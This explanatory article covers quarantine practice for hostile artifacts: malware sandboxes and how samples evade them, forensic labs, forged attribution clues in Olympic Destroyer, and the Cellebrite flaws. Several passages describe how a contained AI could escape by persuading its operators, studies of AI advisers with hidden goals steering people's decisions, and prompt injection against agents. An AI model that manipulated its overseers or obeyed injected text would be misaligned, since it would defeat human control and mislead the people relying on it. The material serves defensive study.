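# Quarantine protocols for analyzing artifacts that may be built to manipulate the analyst

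## What it means for an artifact to target its analyst

A malware sample can infect the computer of the person analyzing it, and a document or an AI system's output can leave its reader with a false belief that someone intended them to form. Quarantine protocols are rules about where people examine such material, who may look at it, and what may leave quarantine afterwards. The artifact is the thing being examined, which may be a file, a device, a signal, a text or an AI's output. The analyst is the human or AI system that examines and reports on it. Most existing protocols deal with hostile programs and are much less useful when the harm comes through reading.

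### A file that misled its readers

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Olympics website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. Copies of the malware, which researchers called Olympic Destroyer, soon reached VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspect files for others to scan and study. Analysts wanted to know what it did and who had made it.

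Careful analysts could find out fairly easily what the OlympicDestroyer worm did. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, a post on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research blog, describes how the worm collected passwords from each machine, added them to its own code and used them to spread, while a second component spent an hour destroying files on network shares. Researchers ran the worm in a sandbox, a disposable, monitored computing environment for suspect programs. Some then uploaded the copies it had made there to VirusTotal, so several samples on the site contain login details from sandbox machines.

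Attempts to identify the malware's author went badly. One firm reported links to Chinese groups, and press articles pointed to Russia. Another firm saw similarities to Lazarus, a hacking group that many researchers tie to North Korea. Then Kaspersky's software found what looked like proof. A fingerprint in the file-wiping component exactly matched earlier Lazarus malware and no other file the company knew of. The fingerprint was the "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's development tools write into a program, listing the tools used to build it.

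Kaspersky's analysts found that the header did not match the program. According to a technical follow-up on Securelist, the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's toolset. But the code referred to a library that did not exist when that version was current, and it began with a startup routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus sample. Two years later, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) attributed the attack to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, whose cyber unit had tried to pass for North Korean and Chinese hackers.

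The forged header sat in a part of the file that only a specialist would read, and its only effect was on what the specialist would conclude, not on any computer. Even a perfectly isolated sandbox would not have helped, because the analyst would still have read the same bytes.

### Code execution, concealment and persuasion

An artifact can defeat analysis by running code on the analyst's machine, hiding its behavior, or changing the analyst's judgment.

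Code execution is harm done by making the analyst's machine run the artifact's instructions. Standard practice is strongest against this kind of harm. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-44*, describes "detonation chambers", isolated environments where an organization opens suspect attachments and links to check them for malicious code.

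Concealment makes the report wrong by hiding evidence from the analyst, without harming the machine. Olympic Destroyer erased the Windows event logs, where investigators would normally look for traces, and some malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it is.

An artifact persuades when its content influences what a reader believes or does. The false Lazarus fingerprint is an example. The analyst can see that content.

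Attackers also combine persuasion with code execution. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) described how a group that Google attributed to North Korea befriended people who study software flaws, proposed joint work and then sent them a programming project that launched hidden malware when they built it. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) reported a new campaign, probably by the same people, that used a software flaw that the maker had not yet fixed.

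### Why manipulation is hard to recognize from inside

Manipulation is persuasion that works through falsehood or weaknesses in the reader's judgment. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from rational persuasion by how it influences the reader. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the reader's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

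Researchers disagree in practice about what counts as manipulation, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges, and philosophers have no agreed test either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason (often by staying hidden), as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure. Each misses cases that seem obvious. For example, nagging and guilt trips are rarely hidden, so a test that requires hidden influence would miss most of them.

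Trickery is probably the most useful of these ideas for someone reading a hostile file. The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom the encyclopedia quotes, wrote that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". If the disguise works, the reasons seem good and the conclusion seems to follow, just as in a sound argument. So the reader can't rely on the feeling of having weighed the evidence to tell manipulation from sound argument.

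Checking the facts helps only up to a point, because a manipulator can choose which true statements to present. Patients are more likely to accept an operation when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent fatality rate. Some of Olympic Destroyer's resemblance to Lazarus code was also real.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) calls manipulation most dangerous when the target does not fully realize how it is shaping their judgment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers asked people who had used a shopping chatbot whether it had steered them toward sponsored products. Many had not noticed any steering. Of those who had, 80.1 percent named the promoted product in the main persuasion condition and 68.0 percent did so in a subtler one. A trained analyst would start out more suspicious than these shoppers.

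Analysts can't reliably tell whether an artifact is influencing them by counting suspicious phrases. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed participants' minds.

### Lampson's confinement problem and its reverse

An isolated program can still do damage. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who blocks all unauthorized access and then runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program might still pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem and listed seven ways a program could leak data.

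A confined program can leak data in obvious ways, such as writing it to a file that the program's owner can read later. It can also use channels that nobody meant to carry data. For example, the owner must receive a bill for the program's use, and the program can encode data in the amount. If the system refuses to open a file that another program is already using, the confined program can open a file to signal a 1 or leave it alone to signal a 0, and an accomplice program can read the digit by trying to open the same file. With two more files as clock signals, one to announce that a digit is ready and one to confirm receipt, the two programs can transmit a message of any length. A program can also signal by varying how hard it works the machine while an accomplice watches how fast everything else runs. That signal is noisy, but with suitable encoding the message gets through as long as the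 work has any effect on speed.

Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which exist for some purpose other than communication. He proposed closing legitimate and covert channels by "masking", in which the customer decides in advance everything that goes into them. For example, the customer computes the bill from a published price list, and the operating system slows the program down so that its timing reveals nothing. Where masking takes too many resources, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by the security researcher Steven Lipner, who thought that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of performance but that closing covert ones carried "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

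In all of this, the danger is that information escapes to the program's owner. The analyst of a hostile artifact also faces the reverse problem, in which the attack comes through the output the analyst meant to receive. Running the program or reading the text can then do harm even if nothing leaks.

Lampson mentioned that a program might simply give wrong results, but set the problem aside. He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and noted that a dissatisfied customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence. That evidence doesn't help against persuasion, because a customer persuaded by the output is not dissatisfied. Masking also fails, because a customer who could specify the whole output in advance would have no reason to run the program. The limit on capacity is the only one of Lampson's remedies that remains useful against persuasion.

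*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers how to test an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, without knowing its motives. It proposes layers of software protection, so that a system that breaks through one meets another. But an AI that can influence its operators through what it tells them doesn't need to break the remaining layers, so the paper rates such routes as more critical to defend than most. One defense it considers is to let the AI reply only to a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and his colleagues thought this would work but would make the AI far less useful and harder to study.

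### Counting output in bits

An output limit is a cap on how much information, or which answers, may pass from the artifact's side to the reader. A channel that can deliver any one of N messages carries at most log₂ N bits per use, so a yes or no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight categories at most three. Twenty yes or no answers carry up to twenty bits, enough to pick out one of about a million patterns. A page of 2,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, can hold up to 16,000 bits. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could still leak "a few bits or tens of bits".

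The count of possible messages has to include everything the reader can observe. If the artifact's side can decline to answer as well as say yes or no, there are three possible messages, and the limit rises to about 1.6 bits. If the delay before an answer can vary, the delay also carries information.

Limiting how many bits an artifact can send reduces the number of possible messages, but not the damage each one can do. A single false "yes" to the question "is this file safe to open?" may be all an attacker needs. A tight limit still helps, because the attacker can only choose among answers that the reader wrote beforehand. The reader can then prepare for each answer, including the possibility that it is false. This is the appeal of an oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions.

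### The parts of a quarantine

A quarantine is the full set of rules on where an artifact is examined, by whom, and what may leave. Practices differ a good deal between fields, but they draw on the same six parts:

- Isolation keeps the artifact away from networks and from other work. Its strictest form is the air gap, the absence of any network connection between a machine and the outside. Weidemann advised a milder version: separate physical or virtual machines for browsing, for contact with other researchers, for files from third parties and for one's own research.
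- Disposable equipment lets the analyst start clean. Babcock and colleagues wanted hardware that testers can restore to a pristine state, which means the system under test must never be able to rewrite its firmware.
- Restricted output covers both the size and the form of what leaves, from a free written report down to one bit.
- Monitoring records what the artifact does and stops the examination if something goes wrong. The artifact must have no control over the logs.
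- Separation of roles means that the person who reads the artifact is not the person who decides what to do about it.
- Rules for release or destruction settle who may pass the material on and when to erase it. They do most good if someone writes them before the reading starts.

No single part of a quarantine is enough. Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap reduces the number of channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware. Some parts also work better for machines than for people, since an analyst can wipe a laptop after opening a bad file but cannot erase the memory of having read it.

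### Fixed and interactive artifacts

Olympic Destroyer was a fixed artifact, so the attackers had to guess in advance who would read it and what would convince them. They counted on some researcher knowing about Rich headers, finding the forged one and trusting it. This was risky because, as Securelist observed, attackers can hardly gauge how sophisticated a researcher will be. Kaspersky's analysts noticed the match on 13 February and found it too good to be true. Because the file did not change during the analysis, they could take it apart slowly, hand it to colleagues and compare it with other copies. One copy, which the attackers had apparently compiled in a hurry, still had its genuine header.

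An interactive artifact gathers information about its reader and adapts. The people behind the campaign that Weidemann described could do the same. When viewers pointed out that a video they had posted of a supposed attack on Windows was fake, they used a second account to insist it was "not a fake video".

AI systems can now hold such conversations. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions about hiring, investment and similar matters, sometimes with an AI adviser that had a hidden goal. When participants with such an adviser had no protection, 65.4 percent of their decisions matched the AI's goal, including decisions by people who would have chosen the same way anyway. Giving the AI a personality profile of each participant did not make it significantly more successful. The advantage of conversation may come less from knowing the reader's character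 than from answering objections as they arise, but the study did not test that.

Akbulut and colleagues made a more direct comparison between conversation and fixed text. Some participants discussed a topic with a model for at least five exchanges, while others read one-sided information cards. The model could change beliefs and behavior, though results differed by topic and country. The conversations and the cards also differed in content, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from the interaction.

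Whether something is a fixed artifact can depend on the reader's position. For example, the transcript of a conversation with an AI is fixed for anyone who reads it later.

### Language models on both sides

A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can produce an artifact. Increasingly, it is also the analyst, reading files, web pages and messages on someone's behalf. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material it reads as instructions or trusted system messages. The attack blurs the distinction between code execution and persuasion because the model receives both instructions and evidence as text in the same input.

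Prompt injection requires no special access. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests it on copies of six well-known sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, because anyone can write the reviews, comments and posts that an AI agent reads on them. Malware authors have started to put prompt injections in their programs too.

Placing a model between the artifact and a human does not necessarily protect the human. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, one group of attacks on AI agents is really aimed at the person behind the agent. These attacks use misleading summaries, send so many approval requests that the person stops paying close attention, and exploit the habit of trusting what a machine reports.

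## Malware sandboxes

Security companies receive far more suspect files than people could examine by hand, so they have automated much of the work. In a typical analysis, software inspects the file, runs it on a disposable machine and writes a report for an analyst.

### The steps of an analysis

The analysis begins with static inspection, which means examining the file without running it. The file's code cannot execute at this stage unless it exploits a flaw in the inspection tools. The quickest check is to compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and look it up in a database such as VirusTotal. Malware writers can easily defeat this lookup, because changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (Abuadbba, Lamont et al., 2025) studied about 4 million Windows program files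 from VirusTotal. Ordinary hashes linked at most 18.5 percent of them to other files, and "fuzzy" hashes, which tolerate small changes, linked at most 20.7 percent. By contrast, about 80 percent used the same list of Windows functions as another file, and an analyst can often guess from that list what a program does.

Static inspection works poorly on concealed code. Many malware authors "pack" their programs by compressing the code, which becomes readable only when the program runs, so the analyst has to run it.

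The sample runs in a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a whole computer. The operator sets the machine up once and saves its state as a snapshot. Any damage the sample does should stay inside the virtual machine. In a large experiment for *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), Maffia, Nisi and colleagues ran 150 virtual machines on one server and filled each with documents and spreadsheets to make it look like someone's office computer.

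A sample with an open internet connection could attack other people's machines or alert its owner to the analysis. With no connection it may do nothing, because a lot of malware waits for instructions or downloads its main components. Operators compromise by filtering the traffic, or by running fake servers that answer the sample's requests. Filters can leak, though, because sandboxes commonly block ordinary web traffic but let programs look up the addresses of websites. Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, submitted test programs to seven sandbox platforms. The programs encoded their findings in the names of the sites they looked up, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and the researchers' server collected the requests.

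The operator must also decide how long to run the sample. *Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) found that most samples run for either less than two minutes or more than ten, but that 98 percent of the code blocks that ran did so in the first two minutes. Maffia and colleagues allowed five minutes because their monitoring slowed programs so much that this equaled about two minutes and twenty seconds of normal running.

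While the sample runs, monitoring tools record the files it changes, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts. This monitoring is the main defense against concealment. Tools inside the virtual machine collect more detail than tools outside it, but are easier for a sample to detect.

For example, the sandbox service Triage (2026) analyzed a 28-kilobyte script called Inventory_list.js, submitted on 5 November 2026. The script scored 5 out of 10 on static inspection and 10 after a ten-minute run on a Japanese-language copy of Windows 10. Triage's report lists ten warning signs, including a program that unexpectedly started another program.

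Finally, the operator restores the snapshot, which removes anything the sample installed so that it can't affect the next analysis.

### How samples detect a sandbox

A sample that detects the sandbox can withhold its malicious behavior until the run ends. Virtual hardware is the most obvious sign of a sandbox. A disk may be called "VMWare Hard Drive", or the processor may report the name of the virtualization software. A small disk and a single processor are also suspicious, since operators limit each virtual machine's resources to fit many on one server. Defenders respond by renaming devices and returning false answers to the sample's queries.

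Another giveaway is a lack of human use. A fresh snapshot may have no browser history and no mouse movement. According to Sui and colleagues, earlier researchers could use such traces to tell real computers from sandboxes with 92.86 percent accuracy. Operators now add fake usage histories and simulate mouse movements, but malware authors have responded to these measures too. LummaC2, a program that steals passwords and other data, uses trigonometry to detect whether a person is moving the mouse, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Digital Parasite” Warning as Attackers Favor Stealth for Extortion*.

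A sample can also exploit the short running time by waiting. If it asks Windows to pause it for twenty minutes, the sandbox can shorten the pause, but the sample may check the clock afterwards. Pepper, the analysis tool that Maffia and colleagues built, therefore adds the skipped time to every clock reading the sample requests. Some malware wastes time by repeatedly making useless calls to Windows functions. McAfee's *Evolution of Malware Sandbox Evasion Tactics* describes how this overwhelmed some sandboxes until their makers learned to handle it.

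Malware can detect a virtual machine by timing operations that take unusually long there. The ransomware Locky repeatedly timed two Windows functions and checked whether their times differed at least once by the factor of ten that is normal on a real computer. Pepper falsifies the elapsed time, multiplying it alternately by 0.5 and 0.05. Successive readings then differ by about a factor of ten even if the two functions took equally long, so Locky's check passes.

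Old checks for virtual machines have lost much of their value. Sui and colleagues ran 269 of them in February 2026 and found that sandboxes triggered between 1.9 and 7.6 percent, while three real computers triggered 9.1 percent on average, partly because Windows 11 now turns on virtualization features by default. They also found twelve traces of AI software, such as the settings folders of coding assistants, that were on at least one of the real computers but in none of the sandboxes. However, all three computers were powerful and had many AI tools installed. Malware that ran only where it found such traces would also miss many ordinary victims, so the test may appeal mainly to attackers who target software developers.

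When a sample refuses to run, an analyst can find the check in its code and disable it. StealC, another data-stealing program, checks the computer's memory and language, and quits if the date is later than one written into the program. An analyst can write a rule that makes the sandbox skip the date check or the instruction to quit, but writing one by hand takes skill and time. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes ABLE, a system in which language models write the rules, run them in the sandbox and revise the ones that fail. ABLE succeeded on 79 percent of 334 samples, meaning that the rule took effect and the sample ran further than before. A sample counted as a success could still have more checks to come.

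### MIMOSA

Hiding every giveaway at once is impractical. Some fixes slow the machine down, and others are incompatible or create new giveaways. For example, a sandbox can intercept the Windows function that reveals whether a debugger (a tool for stepping through a running program) is attached, but the interception changes data in memory that the sample can inspect. Running the sample on a physical computer avoids most of these problems, but restoring it after each analysis is slow.

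*Reducing Malware Analysis Overhead with Coverings* (Ahmadi, Leach and colleagues, 2021) describes MIMOSA, a system that relies on most malware samples checking for only a few features. Of 1,535 samples that experts had labeled by hand with the exact features each one checked for, none used more than five, and over 600 used just one. MIMOSA considers 39 detectable features in nine families, such as disk capacity, timing and the names of running programs. It runs a sample in several imperfect sandboxes at the same time instead of building one perfect sandbox.

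Suppose a sample quits if it finds a debugger or a disk smaller than 60 gigabytes. To keep it running, a single sandbox must both hide the debugger and have a disk of at least 60 gigabytes, though it may expose any features the sample doesn't check. If B(S) is the set of features that sample S checks and M(C) is the set that configuration C hides, then C covers S when B(S) ⊆ M(C). A group of configurations covers S if at least one of them does. The paper's formal definition is looser because it lets several configurations together hide all the features, but its experiments required a single configuration to do so.

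Ahmadi and colleagues built 13 configurations using four virtualization programs. MIMOSA tries combinations of increasing size and records how many samples each covers and its resource use, such as memory or disk use. It discards a combination if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. It stops when adding another configuration no longer increases coverage. The operator can then choose how much resource use to accept for more coverage. In one comparison, a single configuration covered 1,044 samples and wrote 209 kilobytes per second to disk, while three together covered 1,432 and wrote 397.

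The paper reports that the best single configuration covered 65 percent of the samples and five together covered 97 percent. The second figure is hard to reconcile with its cost tables, where the best combinations cover 1,432 samples, or 93 percent. Either way, combining configurations greatly increased coverage. New malware might be harder to cover, because the researchers designed the configurations with these samples' checks in mind. They also left out the kind of advanced malware that state-backed groups use, and none of their samples checked for signs that the machine had been used.

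### How common evasion is

Estimates vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Maffia and colleagues list earlier studies whose results range from 0.03 percent of 901,294 samples, counting only tricks aimed at one sandbox, to 81.4 percent of 883 samples, counting techniques against virtual machines in general. Another study on their list found that 40 percent of 6,900 samples did less harm when researchers monitored them. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) cites more recent measurements of 40 to 80 percent.

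Maffia and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows programs, including a comparison group of harmless ones, and looked for 53 known techniques. The percentages below are shares of the programs that started successfully.

| Programs | Number that started | Used an evasive technique |
|---|---|---|
| Malware from 2016 | 17,094 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2017 | 18,367 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2018 | 18,852 | 29.8% |
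| Malware from 2019 | 17,173 | 35.8% |
| Malware from 2020 | 18,306 | 40.4% |
| Malware from 697 families, December 2020 to January 2021 | 59,468 | 42.1% |
| Malware from advanced, often state-backed groups | 3,601 | 29.6% |
| Harmless programs | 4,905 | 8.4% |

These figures depend heavily on the researchers' decision to leave out the four most common techniques. One of them, getting the computer's uptime from Windows, appeared in more than 55 percent of the samples in every group. Harmless programs do this too, for example to estimate how long a task will take. When the researchers switched off Pepper's countermeasures to these four techniques, about 92 percent of the samples they tested behaved the same way. Counting the four techniques as evasion would have made the problem look much bigger. But Pepper could not detect undocumented techniques, so the true share may be higher than the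 table shows.

In *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware*, Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022) looked for 92 evasive techniques in 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019 and found a slight increase of 12 percent in evasive malware. Both groups saw bigger changes in which techniques malware used. Maffia and colleagues found that checks for virtual machines became rarer and checks for debuggers more common. They suggest that malware that avoids virtual machines would now miss too many targets, because so many companies run their servers on them.

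Sandbox evasion has remained common since then. The security company Picus ranked it the fourth most common attack technique in its 2026 report, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Flaws that let a sample reach the host

A virtual machine isolates a sample only as well as the software that runs the machine. This software imitates disks, network cards and graphics hardware, and must process any requests the sample sends to them. If it mishandles a malformed request, for example by writing past the end of a block of memory, the sample may be able to run code on the host, the physical computer underneath. Restoring the virtual machine from a snapshot would not remove an infection from the host.

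Shared folders and clipboards add connections between the virtual machine and the host. They can also reveal the sandbox to malware, since many of the samples that Ahmadi and colleagues studied checked for the helper programs that provide such features.

Analysis tools can have similar flaws. A disassembler, which turns a program back into readable instructions, has to interpret bytes that the attacker chose, and analysts may run it on their own computers. A bug in the tool can therefore let the attacker's code run during static inspection. Operators reduce these risks by updating their software, switching off sharing features and keeping the host separate from valuable data and other work. Using a physical computer without virtualization removes one possible source of flaws but also a layer of protection.

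### Campaigns against security researchers

An attacker doesn't need to escape from a sandbox if the analyst opens the file outside it. The North Korean campaign that Weidemann described in January 2021 worked this way. The attackers won researchers' trust partly through a blog analyzing publicly known software flaws. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns North Korean hackers are targeting security researchers* (2021), they tricked real security researchers into writing some of the posts for what looked like a legitimate site.

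Computing's *Google: North Korea is targeting security researchers* reported that many victims' computers were infected just by visiting the attackers' websites, even though they had the latest versions of Windows and Chrome. A researcher who sandboxed every suspicious program might still read a colleague's blog in an ordinary browser.

The later campaign that Google reported in 2023 also used a trojanized analysis tool, a useful program with a hidden harmful function. The attackers published a Windows program that helped researchers download debugging symbols, the names that make a program's code easier to follow. It could also download and run code from a server the attackers controlled. Analysts often give such tools access to their main working computer, so a harmful one starts outside the quarantine.

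In August 2026, the North Korean group Kimsuky used a similar approach when it emailed a Ukrainian security expert an invitation to give a talk in Seoul, pretending to write on behalf of a real cybersecurity conference. *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the email gave genuine details of the conference and offered to pay for travel. The first email contained no malicious link or attachment, so a sandbox would have had nothing to detect. Genians, the security firm that uncovered the campaign, calls the method "reply-driven" in *Kimsuky's Operation GitPower Targeting Ukraine Behind the Front Lines of Russia's War*. The group was probably after information about the war rather than malware research, and most of the attacks the firm observed failed.

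### What sandboxes assume about the reader

The record of a sample's behavior can harm even the software that handles it, although sandbox designers generally treat the record as harmless data. Gkritsis, Patsakis and Stergiopoulos (2025) showed this in *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization*. Their test program started a copy of itself, which started another, and so on. Deep in the chain, the program opened a connection that would let an attacker control the machine. Many sandboxes store such a chain as nested records, but common storage formats and databases often allow only about 64 to 128 levels.

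Seven of the 18 security products tested failed in some way. Some rejected the data or displayed an incomplete report, and in some cases the malicious action took place but was never shown to the analyst. The sample hadn't hidden from the monitoring tools or tampered with them. Products that stopped the program early avoided the problem, but a sandbox has to let a sample run to study it. Several makers have since fixed the flaws.

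A complete report can also cause trouble, because it includes text that the sample's author chose, such as file names, commands and on-screen messages, which the analyst needs to see. Forged clues about authorship get into the report in the same way. So can text addressed to AI models, which is one way to obstruct the automated AI analysis that Fetterman (2026) discusses in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. The reader, whether human or machine, has to remember that an attacker may have written parts of the report.

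## Forensic laboratories and air gaps

Forensic examiners study seized computers and phones to learn what people did with them. A court may later rely on their findings, so they have to show that nobody changed the evidence, whereas a sandbox operator can let a sample wreck the machine it runs on. Most laboratory procedures are meant to protect the evidence, and they do much less to protect the examiner from what the device contains.

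### From seizure to report

An examination starts with the request. *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Examinations*, last revised by the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) in July 2025, tells examiners to check their legal authority first, because it may cover only certain dates, types of data or search terms. Examiners also establish the scope and purpose of the work.

Examiners next copy the device. Simply connecting a drive to a computer can alter the drive, because the operating system may open files and change their recorded access times. Examiners therefore connect the drive through a write blocker, a device or program that stops any command that might change the drive's contents. Forensic Focus' *New NIST Forensic Tests Help Ensure High-Quality Copies of Digital Evidence* compares a write blocker to a one-way valve, which lets data flow from the seized device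 to the copying computer but not back.

*Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman et al., 2022), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes changes to stored data that a write blocker can't prevent. Solid-state drives move data around to spread the wear on their memory, and may erase deleted data that an examiner could otherwise recover. Phones are harder to protect, because examiners usually can't use a write blocker on them. Examiners must also cut off the phone's network access so that nobody can change its contents remotely. Some methods require the examiner to load a tool onto the phone, which overwrites part of its memory.

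Examiners usually copy a drive as a bit-for-bit image, a file that reproduces everything on the drive, including deleted data that has not been overwritten. They record the image's hash. Anyone can compute the hash again later, and a different result shows that the image has changed. With a good hash function, forging a match is impractical. For an n-bit hash, finding a second file with the same hash as a given file takes about 2^n attempts by brute force. Finding any two files with the same hash takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, or about 2^128 for a 256-bit hash.

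According to Forensic Focus' *Safeguarding Digital Evidence*, the imaging tool also logs when copying started and ended. The examiner then seals the original in a tamper-evident bag and works only on the image.

The examiner works in what SWGDE calls an "isolated, secure, known environment", using tools that the laboratory has updated and tested. The laboratory can keep cases apart by using a fresh virtual machine for each one or by restoring the workstation from a clean copy. The examiner accounts for all the storage space on the drive, looks for hidden volumes and mislabeled files, recovers deleted data and checks for programs that hide or destroy evidence. Lyle and colleagues warn that recovered data may mix fragments of unrelated files, and that a second-hand drive may still hold a previous owner's data.

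The examiner records the tools, the hashes and the source of each finding throughout the examination. The final report should let someone else repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

### Protecting the evidence and protecting the examiner

Write blockers, hashes and sealed bags protect the integrity of evidence, but they don't protect the laboratory from malicious data. A write blocker still lets the examiner's computer read data from the evidence, and that data could carry an attack. Only isolating the workstation and restoring it between cases limit what such an attack could reach.

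A hash shows that the image hasn't changed since the examiner computed the hash, but not that the contents were genuine to begin with. If a computer's owner planted a false letter or changed a file's date before the police arrived, the image will preserve the forgery. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may be hard to detect and that finding them depends on the examiner's skill. An unchanged image still helps by letting a second examiner start again from the same data.

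### Flaws in Cellebrite's software

In April 2021 the makers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, described how a phone could attack the computer that examines it. Their target was Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells two widely used programs to police forces and governments. UFED copies a phone's data to a Windows computer, and Physical Analyzer turns the copied files into a form an investigator can browse. Cellebrite had recently announced that Physical Analyzer could handle Signal messages from unlocked Android phones, and Stanford CIS (2021) describes Signal's investigation as apparent retaliation.

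Like a disassembler, Cellebrite's software has to interpret data that someone else controls, in this case files from many different apps, so a malformed file may be able to run code on the examiner's computer. In *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021), Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, reported that his team found few of the usual defenses against this. For example, the software included a video library from 2012 that had missed more than a hundred security updates.

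According to moxie0, one specially formatted file in any app on a phone could alter the report on that phone and every earlier and later report made on the same machine. It could add or remove messages, photos or contacts without any detectable change to timestamps or checksums. In the published video, a message box appeared when UFED reached the file, which showed that the code ran but not that it could rewrite reports undetected. Code that can run freely on the machine could plausibly do so, since the same machine produces the reports and their checksums.

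Signal did not publish the technical details, but it offered to share them with Cellebrite if Cellebrite would tell other companies about the flaws it exploits in their products. The post also hinted that Signal would start placing "aesthetically pleasing" files on some users' phones. It mentioned only a small percentage of established accounts, although 9to5Mac reported that this would apply to all users.

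Cellebrite released updates to both programs within days. It told customers that the updates fixed a recently identified vulnerability and that it had found no case of anyone exploiting the flaw in real use.

Stanford CIS argued that the flaws undermined the tools' basic purpose of producing evidence sound enough for a court. Using a separate clean machine for each phone would at least stop one phone from corrupting reports on others. Checking the results with a different company's software would also help, but only if the examiner makes a new copy from the phone, because an attack during copying may have falsified the first one.

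### How air gaps fail

SWGDE recommends isolation but does not require an air gap, because forensic tools may need the internet for updates or to confirm a license. A laboratory that does disconnect its machines still has to bring data in and take reports out, usually on removable drives, which can carry malware across the gap.

The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that researchers identified in 2010 and that many of them attribute to the United States and Israel. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives and probably reached the plant through contractors whose computers were infected. It exploited several Windows flaws, including one in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, which meant that opening a folder on the drive was enough to infect the computer. A write blocker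 would not have prevented this, because the computer only had to read the drive.

Once inside, Stuxnet didn't need instructions from outside. It carried the sabotage code, and the machines it infected could pass updates to each other over the local network. One version deceived the plant's operators by recording normal sensor readings and replaying them during the attack. The operators were in much the same position as an analyst who sees a hostile artifact only through instruments the artifact controls.

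Forensic laboratories are especially exposed to malware on removable media because they often have to examine seized drives. They can reduce the risk by reading unknown drives on a separate machine, using a different operating system from the one the malware probably targets, and moving results out in simple formats such as plain text.

Air-gapped computers can also leak data through covert physical channels. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University have transmitted data from isolated machines through heat, radio emissions from display cables and the blinking of a hard drive's light. The heat channel carried only a few bits an hour, while the light carried thousands of bits a second. Most of these attacks require malware already on the isolated machine and a receiver nearby. Like Lampson's covert channels, these channels threaten secrecy rather than the reader's judgment.

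### The forged clues in Olympic Destroyer

The Rich header that Olympic Destroyer's developers copied from Lazarus was one of many misleading clues in the malware. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reviewed most of the others in February 2018. They included similarities to code used by APT3 and APT10, hacking groups that researchers link to China, and to NotPetya, destructive malware from 2017.

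| Clue | Suspect | Problem with the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a file called evtchk.txt | Lazarus, which used the name evtchk.bat in a bank attack | The name was public |
| Overwrites only the start of large files | Lazarus | The method was public |
| Shares 18.5 percent of its code with a password-stealing tool | APT3 | The tool came from Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download |
| Contains a function for making encryption keys that one firm had seen only in APT10's malware | APT10 | Another author could have copied it |
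| Contains parts of EternalBlue, an attack that NotPetya used | NotPetya's authors | The parts were public, and the malware never used them |

Automated tools also had trouble with these clues. According to Securelist, Microsoft's security team announced that the malware used a related attack called EternalRomance, apparently because an internal detection system had flagged it, but retracted the claim a couple of days later.

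The matching Rich header looked like stronger evidence than any of these clues, but other facts counted against Lazarus. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters that it never stored in the program, whereas Olympic Destroyer contained the password "123". North Korea also had little reason to attack a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending.

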